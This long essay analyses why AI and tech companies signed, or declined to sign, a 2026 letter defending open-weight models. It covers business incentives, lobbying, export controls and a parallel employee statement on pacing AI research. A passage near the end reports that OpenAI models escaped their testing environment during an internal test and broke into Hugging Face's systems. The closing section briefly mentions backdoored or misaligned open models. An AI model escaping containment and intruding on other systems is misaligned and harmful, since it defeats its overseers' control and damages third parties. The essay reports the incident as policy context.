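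For now, Nvidia is still a major partner and supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Antipov's *Дженсен Хуанг начал войну за открытые нейросети ради спасения империи Nvidia* (2026; roughly, "Jensen Huang has started a war for open neural networks to save the Nvidia empire") summarizes reporting from The Register that Nvidia could invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, though many of its deals with AI companies were not yet binding. Nvidia was also reportedly discussing up to $250 billion in financial backing to help OpenAI rent data center capacity. In the week of the letter, it invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

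Nvidia has so much at stake in closed labs that it can't want open models to ruin them. This helps explain why Huang always defends both open and proprietary models. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing," he said at GTC, Nvidia's conference, as quoted in Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. He may believe this, but any other position would also offend some of his customers.

#### Nvidia's own open models

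Nvidia reportedly plans to spend $26 billion on open models, and it had been releasing them long before the letter. In *NVIDIA Launches Open Models and Data to Accelerate AI Innovation*, Catanzaro counts more than 650 open models and 250 open datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The models include some for robots, designing proteins and reading medical scans. The best-known family, Nemotron, handles language, and Briski reported more than 45 million downloads of its models.

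Nvidia gives these models away, but it offers them as ready-made packages that are easy to run on the chips it sells, which Catanzaro calls "NVIDIA-accelerated infrastructure". He lists seven software companies that were using Nemotron: ServiceNow, Palantir, Cadence, CrowdStrike, PayPal, Synopsys and Zoom. All of them except PayPal later signed the letter. Nvidia would have known whom to contact at these companies, but that doesn't prove it recruited them, since companies that use open models have their own reasons to defend them.

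Nvidia's Nemotron models were not strong enough to replace the Chinese ones. The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, came out in June with 550 billion parameters and scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's model before K3. If Washington had blocked Chinese models that summer, some American companies would have moved to Nemotron, and others would have gone back to closed models, including Google's, which run on Google's own chips. Nvidia therefore had a reason to defend the Chinese models even though they competed with its own.

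### Microsoft and Amazon

On launch day, Nadella (2026) called open-weight models "essential to a healthy AI ecosystem". He was blunter in an interview for The Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella*. He complained that a few companies were telling the public that white-collar jobs would disappear and that AI might even be a weapon, while asking for all the electricity they could get. He didn't think people would put up with a handful of models "doing all of the learning for the world". He didn't name the companies, but the Journal identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three building the most advanced closed models.

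Nadella had a related warning for Microsoft's business customers. Eight days before the letter, Nolan (2026) reported in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that he was concerned companies were handing their know-how to the AI labs. The signatories make much the same point when they write that customers fear losing "the knowledge and capabilities they build over time" and that open weights would let them keep the value of what they learn. This passage sounds much more like Nadella than Huang, who talks mostly about hardware, adoption and security. The resemblance is another reason to think that Microsoft had a large part in the text.

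Microsoft's commercial interest is easiest to see in its cloud business, which rents computers to other companies and sells them access to models. Microsoft sells OpenAI's closed models there and owns a large stake in OpenAI. The same cloud also offers Nemotron and, since October, the open-weight version of Meta's latest model. A customer who chooses any of these models rents Microsoft's computers.

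In the invented example, a cloud company supplies the $0.40 of computing and, when it resells a closed model, also takes a share of the $0.60. It loses that share when a customer switches to open weights, so it comes out ahead only if use grows enough to make up for the loss. But the developer of a closed model can raise its price, sell through a rival cloud or start selling to customers directly, and it can't do any of this with open weights that Microsoft already has on its own machines. Offering good open models should therefore help Microsoft negotiate with OpenAI, even if most customers never pick them.

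Microsoft has contributed much less to open models than Nvidia has. It has long published the weights of its small Phi models, but it is much better known for selling OpenAI's closed models.

Amazon doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it signed. As a cloud company, it is in much the same position as Microsoft. It sells Anthropic's Claude and also offers open-weight models, and it can rent its Trainium chips to anyone whose model runs well on them. Amazon launched its own Nova language models as closed models in 2024.

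Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, the most prominent company that refused to sign. If open models force Claude's price down, Amazon's stake will be worth less. Amazon's cloud business would recover part of the loss, because customers who leave Claude for an open model still need to rent computers somewhere. Cheap open models would therefore hurt Amazon less than Anthropic, but Amazon has less to gain from them than a cloud company with no stake in a closed lab.

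Amazon probably signed between 28 July and 2 August, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that he didn't support banning open-weight models. His statement may have made the decision easier, because Amazon could join the coalition without contradicting its partner on the main request. Whether Amazon waited for him is not public.

Neither company can count on getting the best open models for free. K3's license sets an extra condition for large hosts, and Meta has since attached commercial conditions of its own. Cloud companies want models to be free so that customers spend their money on computing, but the developers of the largest open models want a share of that money.

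### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg published his case on 10 August, 17 days after the letter, in a Meta essay titled *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that AI is safest when nobody has much more of it than anyone else. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, because money already buys better lawyers. He makes the same argument about business and computer security. The courtroom example suits his argument because a trial, unlike most other conflicts, gives both sides a turn to speak and has a judge to decide between them.

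Mark Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were talking about. He also warned that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models take the lead.

Zuckerberg went further than the letter on distillation. The signatories had accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a real concern. He wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). The article also reports that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer that is behind gains the most from such a rule because it has the most to learn from its competitors' outputs.

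#### Advertising and lock-in

PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counts 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", although Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. For Meta, language models are mainly useful for building features that keep people on its apps, where they see ads. If the whole industry makes these models better and cheaper, Meta's ad business benefits, even if Meta earns nothing from the models directly.

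Zuckerberg used to say this fairly openly. In an earlier essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, he wrote that Meta needed access to the best technology without "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem" where others could restrict what it built. This motive is more convincing than the balance of power because it concerns a specific danger to Meta. The signatories raise the same worry about dependence on behalf of ordinary customers.

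But advertising can't be the full explanation, because it has paid for Meta's AI through two changes in the company's policy on weights. Meta released its Llama models openly for years. After users responded coolly to Llama 4, it formed a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break with Llama, although Zuckerberg promised at the time that open models would follow. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* recalls that Meta declined to release Muse Spark's weights on safety grounds. Four months later, Zuckerberg argued that holding capabilities back leads to centralization.

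Meta earns its money from ads, so it can live with either policy. The competition is probably what changed. Chinese developers had replaced Llama as the default choice for anyone who wanted to download a strong model, and an American company had an opening to win that position back.

#### Did any launch signatory sell a closed frontier model?

Tom's Hardware wrongly stated on launch day that none of the 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. It also said that the model developers among them, including Meta, all published weights already, which is misleading about Meta.

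Even leaving aside Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models and not its own, the signatories included Meta, which claimed to have a frontier model, meaning one at or near the top. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) announced the model on 9 July, 15 days before the letter, along with a new service that let developers use it without getting its weights. Quartz (2026) reports that Zuckerberg described its ability to reason and use tools as "state-of-the-art or very close to it" and said that it beat Google's Gemini on a range of tests. He was promoting his own product, and a strict reader could say that Muse Spark 1.1 was a step below the frontier.

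Meta signed the letter, which warned of lock-in to a single provider, two weeks after it began selling a closed model. At least two other original signatories, Replit and Box, had already tried the model and helped launch it as early partners. An executive at Box called it "competitive with today's leading frontier models" in a testimonial that Meta published.

#### What Meta released after signing

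Meta then released weights, which the letter did not require. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a small, permissively licensed model that runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card (Reuters, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). Zuckerberg also promised to open a version of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta announced the model on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, making it less than a third the size of K3. The title compares it only with other US models, so a Chinese model could be more capable. Meta gave it extra safety training before release. The license has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some will have to pay.

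Meta thus kept more control over the stronger model than over the small one. The releases still show that Meta meant at least part of what it signed, but not that the letter changed its plans, since Zuckerberg had already promised open models in April.

### Mistral, Reflection and Arcee

The smaller developers' product is open-weight models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said at GTC that open models should be the basis for all the world's AI software and that an open ecosystem would give everyone fair access to the technology. Misha Laskin, head of the American startup Reflection AI, called models "fundamental knowledge infrastructure" that "yearns for openness". He expected open models to match the powerful closed ones within a couple of years.

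Companies that publish their weights usually make money by selling hosting, help with adapting the model to a customer's own data, or a license for uses that the free one excludes. The free download brings in customers who would otherwise never have heard of a small lab. It also reassures banks and government ministries that they could keep running the model if the lab went out of business. A startup with a fraction of OpenAI's money would find it very hard to win those customers with a closed model that was also weaker.

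Mistral has published weights since its first model in 2023, although it has sold some of its stronger models only as a service. The American startups Reflection and Arcee AI also publish theirs, according to Tom's Hardware. A general restriction on downloadable models would threaten these three companies much more than it would Nvidia or Microsoft, which could still sell chips and data center capacity.

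But Mistral, Reflection and Arcee have different interests from Nvidia when it comes to Chinese models. K3 helps Nvidia because whoever runs it needs chips, but it competes directly with the three companies, since it is stronger than their own models and free to download. A ban limited to Chinese models would remove their toughest rivals. The two American startups would benefit most, because a rule against foreign models could also cover Mistral, depending on how officials drafted it. The letter didn't mention China, so all three could sign it without saying which outcome they preferred.

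Mistral and Reflection had another reason to stay close to Nvidia. Mistral was building a model with Nvidia that was to be the basis for the next generation of Nemotron, and both labs belonged to the group Nvidia had formed to develop open models. Nvidia's contributions to that group include computing power, which small labs are usually short of. This doesn't make the labs' support for the letter insincere, since they had chosen open weights long before anyone asked them to sign. But because they rely on Nvidia's help, their agreement with it isn't independent evidence for the letter's position.

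### The objection about Nvidia's CUDA software

A critic in Forbes argued that the signatories want openness where they don't compete, and gave Nvidia's CUDA as the obvious example. CUDA, which Nvidia keeps closed, is the software programmers use to run calculations on its chips. A program written for CUDA won't run on an AMD or Intel chip until someone converts it, and many customers who have built on CUDA for years find it expensive to leave. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article wanted Huang to open Nvidia's software "as a show of good faith", so that AMD's and Intel's chips could compete on equal terms.

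The criticism is fair of Nvidia but less fair of the coalition as a whole. Meta and Mistral do compete in models, and they give away weights that cost them a great deal to produce. Nvidia also gives away weights, but doing so helps it sell chips, and it keeps control of CUDA, the software that stops its customers from buying other companies' chips. The letter's warning about becoming "locked into a single provider" describes that dependence quite well.

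Nvidia's defenders can point out that the signatories asked for permission to publish weights, not for Washington to require anyone to publish them. A company can support that request and keep its own software closed, just as Anthropic may keep Claude closed. Nvidia's position is therefore consistent, but that doesn't help customers who are locked into CUDA.

The best reply is that open weights make CUDA easier to escape. Someone who uses a closed model has no say in which chips it runs on. Someone who has the weights can move them to any chip for which a programmer has written the necessary software. Meta's October release is a good example. Meta prepared Muse Spark Open for chips from AMD, Apple and Intel as well as Nvidia, and its main demonstration used two linked Apple desktop computers with no Nvidia chips at all. (Apple, which never signed the letter, got an excellent advertisement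 out of it.)

Two desktop computers in an office are very different from a service with thousands of simultaneous users, and many companies will keep buying Nvidia's chips for such services because their engineers already know CUDA. Still, the signatories predict that open weights will increase competition among chips, and it would be odd for Nvidia to endorse that if it expected open models to tie customers more tightly to CUDA. AMD and Intel, which have the most reason to resent CUDA, are both on the final list of signatories.

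## Why OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed

OpenAI had more reason not to sign the letter than any other company that did. It makes money by selling access to closed models, and a free model that is nearly as good pushes down the price OpenAI can charge. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) came out three days before the letter and less than a week before OpenAI signed it. It quoted an op-ed by Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark, who wrote that nearly everyone in the AI economy had a reason to prefer open models except Anthropic and OpenAI, "whose fortunes depend on keeping it closed".

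Google and SpaceX can better withstand cheap rivals, because Google also earns money from advertising and SpaceX from rockets and satellites. But both sell closed models, Gemini and Grok, and in the invented example of the $1.00 task, the seller of the closed model lost its whole margin however much demand grew. Google would recover some of that loss by renting out its own chips through its cloud business.

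These three companies' signatures challenge the idea that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Axios put infrastructure companies on one side and skeptical frontier labs on the other. Among the big American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling their own closed models, and OpenAI signed while Anthropic did not. The idea holds up even less well if it covers every company that sells a closed frontier model, since Google, SpaceX and Meta also signed.

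Business interests predict what companies tell officials better than they predict who signed the letter. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both labs were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI was therefore acting as its business interests would suggest until two or three days before it signed. Signing changed which side OpenAI appeared to be on, but it may not have changed its mind, since a company can worry about the most powerful open models and still oppose a ban.

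### The argument over Dean Ball's posts

Much of the attention on OpenAI that week came from posts by one employee, Dean Ball. He had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy before joining OpenAI in June to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government, and he kept posting after he took the job.

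On 17 July, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Ball wrote on X that "one probable outcome of an open-weight-model-dominant world is full AI communism". He meant that the state would end up providing AI as a public good, as he said China proposed, and companies would no longer sell it. He called this a "dystopian hellscape" and said every advocate of open weights he had met eventually conceded that things would end there. BuzzMachine's *AI Communism* quotes the post and finds it shriller than a tabloid's warnings about socialism.

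Ball's underlying argument, as cloudmagazin (2026) recounts it, was that open weights discourage the investment needed to improve the best models. He thought open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones do. But he argued that if a free model soon matches every new frontier model, investors can't earn back the billions they put into training, so they will stop funding the next one. He therefore considered open weights "inherently decelerationist" and was surprised that people who wanted faster progress liked them so much.

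The part about investment is plausible, though companies such as Nvidia and Meta have reasons to pay for models they give away. The step from there to communism is much weaker. Open-source software has been free for decades, and companies still make money from it without the state taking over. But training a frontier model costs far more than writing most software, so the comparison doesn't fully refute his argument.

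Another of Ball's posts caused more trouble in Washington. He described how officials could discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. For example, the Federal Reserve could issue a bulletin saying that the models might contain backdoors. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote, because a little regulatory risk would be enough to make banks and other regulated companies avoid them. He advised against frightening the biggest cloud companies, since startups would then turn to less reputable hosts. *Build an American Third-Path for AI*, in the newsletter buildingourfuture, reproduces the passage.

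According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), Ball later said he was predicting what the administration would do and didn't think "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" was a good idea. That may well be true, but he wrote his prediction as a set of instructions, and people read it as advice.

David Sacks asked whether Ball was arguing for regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. He also warned that the plan would backfire, because American labs would need approval for their models while Beijing ignored the rules. During this argument, on 19 July, he accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The same day, Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" for claiming that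 agencies such as the Pentagon had sent companies a message by blocking their own staff from using Chinese AI.

Sacks had a point about incentives, but he didn't show that OpenAI had asked for a ban. Warning officials about a risk is different from asking them to remove a competitor, even when the warning helps the company. He later repeated the charge more carefully in a post about Harvey, a startup that had retrained K3 on legal data. Webull reported that he said *some* closed labs would welcome restrictions. Sacks had reservations about K3 too, and in July he had called its rise up the rankings "concerning."

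### What the companies said for themselves

Greg Brockman was the first OpenAI executive to respond in public. When reporters pressed him on 23 July about a possible ban on Chinese open models, he said that "having more models is a good thing" and that OpenAI believed in access. Forlini, who was there, thought he opposed a ban but noted that he never quite said so. Altman was just as vague when he welcomed the letter the next day. Their remarks are consistent with almost any policy, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained its signature any further.

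Google gave reasons for signing. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he was "very happy to support this on behalf of Google", which had long benefited from open source and contributed to it through its open-weight Gemma models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed four of the lab's contributions: JAX, software for running calculations on AI chips; the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and Gemma. Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) includes both statements.

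Google has a good record of sharing research, but only half of Hassabis's examples involve weights, because JAX is code and the Transformer is a published design. Gemini, which Google charges for, is not among them. He also wrote that the world needs a "strong and secure" open ecosystem, and the word "secure" leaves Google room to support some rules later.

Elon Musk endorsed the letter on launch day and later shared a post by Mark Zuckerberg with the comment "Overwhelming support for open source". He didn't say how supporting the letter would benefit SpaceX. His support is consistent with his years of complaints that OpenAI, which he co-founded, stopped being open.

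SpaceX was behind its rivals, which also gave it a commercial reason to sign that neither Google nor OpenAI shared, although the company hasn't stated it. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes SpaceX as long stuck in AI's second tier. A developer with few customers loses little when prices fall, and it gains if the leaders have to charge less. However, SpaceX had introduced Grok 4.5 on 8 July as faster and cheaper than comparable models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and K3 threatened that advantage. By mid-August, Grok 4.6 had roughly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, so SpaceX now has more to lose from free models than when it signed.

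### Their own open-weight models

All three companies had released open-weight models before they signed, which would give them a simple reason to oppose restrictions. Only Google stated this reason. The releases differ a lot in how recent and useful they are.

| Company | Closed models on sale in July 2026 | Latest known open-weight language model when it signed | Release of the weights | License |
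|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Google | Gemini | DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.5 | Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | Restrictive, noncommercial |

(Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source license that allows almost any use, including commercial use.)

OpenAI spent years without releasing the weights of a language model. Early in 2025, in a reply Willison preserved, Altman told Reddit users that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, the larger with about 120 billion parameters. Fortune (2025) called it OpenAI's first open model since GPT-2. OpenAI says it refined the models with a process similar to the one it used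 for o4-mini, a closed reasoning model.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss-120b. Between July and early November 2026 it announced GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna and two GPT-6.1 models, and OpenAI describes none of them as open-weight in its list of releases. In August it published the first results for its own AI chip, whose speed it measured with gpt-oss-120b, by then a year old (OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*). An open model is useful for this because outsiders can run the same weights on other chips and compare.

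Google has released open models much more regularly. Hassabis said that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 300 million times. DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model, came out six weeks before the letter. It writes blocks of text in parallel, while most language models produce one token at a time. Google DeepMind says this makes it about four times as fast (gonioai, *DiffusionGemma*, 2026).

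SpaceX releases the weights of its old models, and it has fallen behind even on that. xAI released the weights of Grok 1 in 2024 and of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Grok 2.5 was already a year old. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* puts the model at 268 billion parameters and describes its license as restrictive and noncommercial. Musk promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In February 2026 he answered "Yes" when asked whether it was still coming, according to TechBriefly (2026), but there is no sign that the weights were ever released.

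SpaceX published the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, nine days before the letter. Users had just discovered that the tool could upload a person's entire directory, and one reported losing control of passwords and private documents this way (Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). Publishing the code let people check what the tool did. That was a sensible response to a scandal, but it is little evidence of SpaceX's plans for its models.

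This reason is convincing for Google, less convincing for OpenAI and weak for SpaceX. It also doesn't explain why any of them would defend K3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and more than 100 times as many as DiffusionGemma. The US government could restrict models of K3's size without restricting these smaller ones. A company that only wanted to protect its own releases could have asked for a rule like that, but OpenAI and Google signed a letter that opposes premature restrictions on open models of any size.

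### A signature that cost little

Signatories promised nothing, so OpenAI and SpaceX could sign without releasing another open-weight model. The text on Microsoft's page also offers closed labs protection they want, because signatories accept "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful distillation. Commercial measures could include terms of service that forbid customers to train a competing model, and a lab could close the accounts of customers who break them.

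This offers little protection against a company in Beijing that opens accounts under false names. It is also unclear when distillation is unlawful, given that copyright doesn't cover a model's outputs. But OpenAI and Google didn't give up any remedy they already had by signing the letter.

The White House was also backing open-weight models that week, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported, so the companies weren't defying it by signing. TechRadar quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "open source is not open season on American IP." A closed lab could support open source, want American IP protected, and sign the letter.

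None of the three companies has said it signed because signing was easy, but none would be expected to say so. Ease can't be the whole explanation, because signing would have been just as easy for Anthropic, which refused even though its chief executive also opposed a ban on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google must have seen some benefit in signing or some harm in staying away.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

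One possible benefit was keeping the government out of decisions about which models a company may sell. In June, officials had shown they could take a closed American model off the market within hours.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, but giving a foreign national access to controlled technology also counts as an export, even if that person is in California. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every user. It disabled both models for all customers that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they also needed a way to check who their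 users were (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

Anthropic later got permission to give Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a license for either model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the order to Lutnick's letter.

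OpenAI scaled back the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026). Brockman told reporters that the company had worked "very closely with the government" before the first rollout in late June. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after a review. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that it was the first American frontier model the government had cleared through an access process.

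Forlini suggests that Brockman and OpenAI may have feared more such reviews, which take time and money with every release. Willison also thought it reasonable to worry about limits on open models "given what happened to Claude Fable 5". Both are inferences, and OpenAI has not confirmed them.

A rule for open models could also apply to closed ones, depending on how officials wrote it. If the rule were based on capability, it would cover closed models too, because they are stronger. A rule against Chinese models would not restrict OpenAI and would remove some of its competitors. The four measures officials had considered in 2025 all concerned Chinese labs or their models, so OpenAI had little to fear from them. Officials had also already taken control of a closed model without first passing any rule about open ones.

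Two other facts weaken this explanation. Anthropic suffered far more from the June order than OpenAI did, but didn't sign. On 29 July, days after OpenAI signed, Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI development. A company that mainly wanted Washington to stay away probably wouldn't have started that conversation. OpenAI may dislike unpredictable orders and prefer rules it has helped to write.

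The June order also has a more direct link to open models. In an August letter, senators argued that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave buyers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A customer who has the weights doesn't lose a model overnight because of an order to its developer. So OpenAI had a good reason to oppose orders like the one against Fable, but it could do that without defending open weights. If anything, the senators' point makes open models look like a bigger threat to OpenAI.

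### The cost of staying off the list

By the evening of 24 July, OpenAI had faced a week of criticism. White House adviser David Sacks had accused the closed labs of trying to kill their competitors, a Pentagon official had insulted one of OpenAI's senior staff, and Axios had grouped the company with Anthropic as an opponent of open models. Then 25 companies published the letter without OpenAI's signature, and the press immediately reported its absence. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the closed-model leaders "who would gain most from a crackdown", a milder version of Sacks's accusation.

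OpenAI signed within about a day. That timing makes this the best explanation for its signature, though it is still an inference. OpenAI had more to protect in Washington than Anthropic did. Brockman had given $26 million to a pro-Trump political fund, and Axios had reported that the quarrel over Ball could bring the company more scrutiny. Signing was unlikely to repair Anthropic's relationship with the administration, which was already so poor that the company had sued the government after officials labeled it a national security risk.

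Signing quietly is consistent with OpenAI wanting to protect its reputation. A loud announcement would have invited questions about what the company had been telling policymakers two days earlier. A quiet signature still removed the company from the list of absentees, and Altman had already made his friendly remark publicly.

Google was under less pressure. Sacks's critics and supporters were arguing about OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither Gurley nor Axios had named Google as an opponent of open models. But coverage of the launch did list Google among the companies that hadn't signed, which was awkward because it publishes the open-weight Gemma models. Google could fix this by signing a letter it already agreed with, and Pichai and Hassabis were happy to say publicly that they agreed. SpaceX was under the least pressure, since Musk had endorsed the letter within hours.

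Customers and partners may have added to the pressure. The day before the letter, nearly 200 startups had asked the White House not to restrict open models, and many startups buy closed models too. Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and resells its models, was collecting the signatures. Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips and had tuned Google's DiffusionGemma to run well on Nvidia hardware. SpaceX had recently bought Cursor, a founding member of Nvidia's group for building open models, and on 27 July SpaceX's AI business became a founding member of another Nvidia alliance. SpaceX's name first appears on the letter at about the same time, so it may have agreed to sign the letter and join the alliance together.

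No company has said that a partner asked it to sign. Anthropic also had close ties to several signatories, including Amazon and Nvidia, but declined to sign. Partners evidently couldn't force a company to sign, though they can make it more likely.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The employees worried that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's control, while competition keeps each lab from slowing down alone. As reasons to take this seriously, Willison mentions that Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own AI tool and that OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol to cut the cost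 of serving its models by 20%.

The first signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026), along with Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, leaving 18 for all other companies combined, including SpaceX. By 2 August the total was 1,324.

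OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The statement was therefore not a revolt of OpenAI's scientists against its management, and OpenAI had backed two public letters in five days. Ball's posts and Altman's admission in 2025 that some colleagues didn't share his view of open models are better evidence of disagreement inside the company. But even Ball's position was closer to what OpenAI had been telling policymakers than the position of the open-weight letter that OpenAI then signed.

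Someone could reasonably sign both texts, because they don't contradict each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" didn't ask for a pause. They wanted to have the tools ready in case they were needed, and they didn't ask for limits on open weights. A government could fund those tools and still let anyone download K3.

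The conflict would begin if governments used the tools, for example if the leading countries agreed to slow down automated AI research after a developer had released weights good enough to do it. Governments could tell labs to stop, but they couldn't recall the copies. They would have to rely on controlling chips, since running a model like K3 well takes dozens of them and doing research with it takes many more. The letter's signatories want policymakers to spread computing power to more startups and researchers, which would give governments more places to watch.

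The letters also differ on when to act. The open-weights signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The employees want to prepare for a harm that hasn't happened yet, because they expect to have little time once it starts. An agreement to pace frontier development would probably have to limit releases of the strongest models, and the companies that signed the open-weights letter would then have to decide whether such limits were still premature.

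If Ball is right that open weights discourage companies from paying for the next frontier model, then open weights would slow frontier development on their own. But the employees asked for a *deliberate* pace, which governments could adjust. A shortage of investors wouldn't give them that, and it would probably hurt the labs that do the most safety research along with the rest.

The question became more urgent for OpenAI in July, when its models escaped from their testing environment during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had signed the open-weights letter at launch. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development as a result. In September, Pachocki wrote in an essay, "An Alien Mind", that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for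 someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He was writing about all labs, and OpenAI had never released the weights of the models that escaped.

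## Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" but was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the open-weights letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Dario Amodei responded to critics in a statement on 27 July. He doesn't say outright why Anthropic didn't sign, but he accepts most of the letter, rejects two of its claims about safety, and asks for mandatory testing, which the signatories might well call a premature restriction.

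### Why Amodei thinks a ban would miss the danger

"Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," Amodei wrote in the statement, published on Anthropic's website. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. Most of the statement is about models that do have dangerous capabilities.

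Amodei has two fears, both of which he had described in a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The larger one is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the public can download the model. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. A rule about what American businesses may run on their servers wouldn't affect such a model.

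He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Here he does think open weights may be riskier than closed ones, because safeguards are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and the developer can't take back a released model. But a ban on business use would mostly stop harmless users, since someone planning an attack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business.

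This argument is convincing about deliberate misuse but less so about misalignment. A respectable company could unintentionally do damage by installing a model that is badly aligned or has a hidden backdoor, and a ban would prevent that. Amodei could answer that testing models for such flaws is better than banning a whole category. Testing is one of the three measures he proposes instead of a ban, along with tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

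### Chip controls

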